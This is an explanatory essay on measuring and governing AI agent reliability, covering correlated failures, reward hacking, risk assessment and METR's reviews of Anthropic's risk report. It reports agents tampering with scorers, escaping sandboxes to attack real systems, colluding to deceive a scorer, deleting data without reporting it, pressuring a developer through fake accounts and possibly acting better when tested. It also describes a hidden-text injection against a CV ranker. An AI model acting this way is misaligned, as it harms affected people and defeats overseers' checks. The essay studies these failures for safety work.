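Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. At level 2, the agent's own checks and stopping rules didn't work. At level 3, the agent did something nobody had authorised, even if every step ran smoothly. For example, an agent that read a private mailbox without authorisation and booked the interview on time would pass any test that checked only the booking.

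One incident can involve all four levels. In Pan and colleagues' example, an agent in a cybersecurity test finds a way out of its isolated environment, continues past the boundary, and affects real systems, while the people running the test are slow to notice. Counting this once at each level would turn one incident into four, so the levels are more useful for diagnosis than for calculating failure rates.

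Pan and colleagues also count some apparent failures as successes. If the interview agent can't tell which of two applicants named Maria Silva it should invite, and asks a recruiter, it has behaved reliably. They count a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure, because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time. For agents that act on the world or keep a memory, they add recoverability (whether people can stop and undo what the agent did) and governability (whether people can audit and constrain it over time) to the Princeton group's four dimensions.

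To control an agent's conduct, they recommend specifying its work as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. Separate software that the agent could not switch off would check every action. For example, it might allow emails only to people with a current application, and no more than two a day to each. The agent's written instructions could contain the same rule, but the software would enforce it even if the agent ignored them.

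### Why a second agent may add little

Companies often use one agent to check another. Suppose a second agent reviews each rejection before it goes out, and each agent misses 10% of unjustified rejections. If their failures were independent, both would miss 10% × 10%, or 1%.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. They registered the plan in advance and scored the results by fixed rules, with no AI judge. When both agents ran on the same fairly small model from the French company Mistral, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

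If the hiring company's two agents were as closely linked, let b be the share of unjustified rejections that both miss. At least one agent misses 10% + 10% − b, so

b = 0.9 × (20% − b)

b ≈ 9.5%

The second agent would therefore reduce the misses from 10% to 9.5%, not to 1%. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link significantly, but choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference. These results come from particular models and tasks, so the 90% figure doesn't apply generally, but assuming that agents' misses are independent probably often overstates the benefit of adding a second agent.

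When every agent has to succeed, multiplying their reliabilities instead underestimates how often the whole system works. If one agent reads the application and another books the interview, and each succeeds 90% of the time, multiplication gives 81%. With failures as closely linked as in the experiment, both would succeed about 89.5% of the time. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017) contains a similar result for ordinary components in series. Assuming independence therefore makes a chain of agents look somewhat less reliable than it is, but the dangerous mistake is that it makes a backup look much more reliable than it is.

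If a company assumes nothing about how its agents' failures are linked, it can guarantee only a low minimum for how often they all succeed. With four agents that each succeed 90% of the time, that minimum is 60%, since their failures might never overlap. With four that each succeed 75% of the time, it is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range of possible success rates by running the agents together and measuring how often they succeed or fail jointly. In one set of four-stage data, adding more of these measurements raised the guaranteed minimum from 25% to 41%. They also prove that fitting a wrong model of how failures are linked can be worse than having little data, because more data then makes the company more confident in the wrong figure.

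Agents can also copy each other's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents on six frontier models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and in the experiments where an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

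This complicates quality management, which depends on recording each failure and sharing the record. If the interview agents can read a log that describes how one of them got around a check, the others may learn to do it. The company should probably keep such reports where only people can read them. It also can't treat 3,000 tasks by agents with a shared record as 3,000 independent tests when it calculates a 3/n bound.

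*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar incident outside the laboratory in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

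### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing failure rates for this kind of conduct. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

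| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be luck. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, which avoids the worst problem with auditors in Gujarat, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

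An average over 25 scenarios can hide failures concentrated in a few of them. An agent that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. For a company whose own work resembled that scenario, 20% would be the more relevant rate.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability tests. This affects the measurement of ability as well as conduct. If an agent completes 80 out of 100 tasks, ten of them by cheating, the tester has evidence of only 70 real successes. According to CyberScoop, the institute also found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training methods are the cause. There is therefore little reason to expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

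A model that scores well on one kind of task may not score well on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The two results are compatible because the versions and tasks differ, but a buyer who saw only one of them would get a misleading picture of the model family.

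*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. As with other collections of incident reports, the total amount of use is unknown.

Even when a company knows the total number of runs, it has to choose which ones to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them among roughly 141,000 records of runs, or about one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched 481 million records and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million. But in a great many of those 481 million runs, the model had no way of reaching a real system. A first pass found possible signs of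 internet access in only 9.2 million.

The four cases weren't independent either, and an engineer could reasonably count them as one failure with four results. All of them occurred in tests from the same outside partner. The partner's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

Rates can be much higher in other conditions. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither this rate nor one in 120 million is what a customer should expect from an agent that books interviews.

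### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

The deepest objection to using failure statistics for AI concerns what happens after the test. It goes as follows.

1. Someone who applies a measured failure rate to future use assumes that failures don't depend on whether anyone is testing or attacking the system.
2. This is roughly true of a bearing, or of a file reader that receives ordinary CVs. Dust and CV templates change, but they don't change in order to defeat the product.
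3. Attackers look for the inputs that make a system fail, and use them again once they have found them.
4. A model might also behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test.
5. So even a very long record of successful tests sets no limit on failures under attack, or on the failures of a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

The third premise is clearly true. Suppose one hidden sentence in a million makes the ranker put an applicant first. A test on 300,000 random CVs would almost certainly miss it. But if someone found the sentence and posted it online, hundreds of applicants could paste it into their CVs in white text, and it would work for all of them. The ranker's failure rate would rise from almost nothing to several per cent without any change to the ranker.

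Engineers can measure how much effort an attack takes. In November 2026, Gray Swan held a public competition to break through models' safeguards. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, if each attempt had the same independent chance. Real attackers also learn from their failures. These rates are still useful for comparing models and for judging how many attempts a company should allow before it blocks an account.

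The fourth premise has a precedent in ordinary engineering. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A model, however, might develop a similar tendency in training without anyone intending it.

People still disagree about whether current models do this to an important degree. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in AISI's exercise, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they detected that they were being tested. Counting failures in more tests of the same kind can't settle this, because both explanations predict few failures.

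Testers could also replay real work, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and compare its conduct there with its conduct in use. If an agent opens private mailboxes in 1% of real tasks but never in tests, the comparison reveals a problem that a longer test would have missed. This works only for misconduct that is fairly common and that somebody notices.

The objection therefore undermines a bare claim such as "no failures in 300,000 tests", but it applies much less to limits on what an agent can do. The interview agent can't read a mailbox it has no access to, whether or not it recognises a test. The gate that denies access is ordinary software, which engineers know how to test. But it also needs testing by people who try to get past it, because a capable agent might look for a way round it, as an attacker would.

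### Estimating a catastrophe that has never happened

For the worst risks of frontier models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, waiting for failures isn't acceptable, and their absence is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, three years without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence only that the average rate is below about one a year.

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with reactor meltdowns, and use probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes three additions for AI. Assessors sample the possible hazards by working through different aspects of the system. They trace chains of causes forwards and backwards between a hazard and a harm. They also document their reasoning and uncertainty, guided by a workbook.

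Suppose assessors want to know how often criminals will use a model to shut down a city's water supply. All the figures here are invented.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously try in a year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a group gets past the model's safeguards | 1% | 30% |
| Chance that the model then supplies the skill the group lacks | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that the water company's defences fail | 1% | 20% |

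Multiplying the low estimates gives one successful attack in a million years, and multiplying the high ones gives about one every three years. This range is nearly useless as a forecast, but it shows that better information would help most in the third row, where the high estimate is 50 times the low one. The developer can test whether its model supplies the missing skill without needing a real attack.

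A Monte Carlo simulation would usually give a narrower result, but only if the errors are unrelated. Assessors who underestimate the model's hacking ability will probably be too optimistic about both the third and fourth rows. Reactor engineers have the same problem with shared causes, but they at least have failure records for pumps and valves.

STPA avoids some of these guesses because it doesn't require likelihoods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies it to a published safety argument about an AI agent that might leak secrets while working inside the company that made it. The analysis found causes that a less structured method could miss. For example, an employee might be responsible for stopping the agent whenever a monitor raises an alarm. She might act too late because the alarm reaches her after the agent has sent the file, or ignore it because the last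 200 alarms were false. A developer can fix both problems without knowing their probabilities, but the analysis doesn't show whether the remaining risk is small enough to release the model.

In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, proposed a risk management framework meant to connect such estimates to decisions. A developer first states how much risk it will tolerate, ideally as a probability of a given amount of harm. It then chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. Each threshold for a risk indicator requires a threshold for a control indicator. For instance, a developer might decide that once a model can complete half of a set of expert hacking tasks, its safeguards must stop 99.9% of attempts at misuse.

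This is better than a promise to "take appropriate measures", because outsiders can check both numbers. The weak point is deriving the thresholds from the tolerated risk. Showing that 99.9% is the right figure would require an estimate like the one for the water supply, which ranged over a factor of 300,000.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, takes a similar approach in its chapter on safety and security. The chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Signing it is voluntary, but these developers must still meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Signatories assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define tiers of risk in advance, decide which tiers are acceptable with a margin for error, and report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

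Unlike the hiring company, a frontier developer that follows the code therefore has to send its reasoning to a regulator. But it still decides how much risk is acceptable, as under Article 9.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example of such reasoning. The 186-page report covers three kinds of catastrophe, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The first involves misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

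That part has much the same structure as an assurance case. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm. It also claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that affects their behaviour in general. It supports this last claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and tests of their conduct. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if some of these claims were wrong.

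The value of four arguments for one claim depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the tests of conduct would be less convincing, and the experience with earlier models might be too, because some of what Anthropic knows about them also comes from tests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that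 its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which makes their criticism more credible.

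The main reason given for reassurance is that current models are too weak to be dangerous, which will stop being true as developers build more capable ones. Under change control, each substantial gain in capability would invalidate the old evidence, and the developer would need a new argument that doesn't rely on the model being weak.

Anthropic does have thresholds meant to warn of this. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that models could speed up AI research. This time METR had extensive access to private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date. METR published this judgement almost four months later, so a developer that waited for it before responding could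 have trained a more capable model in the meantime.
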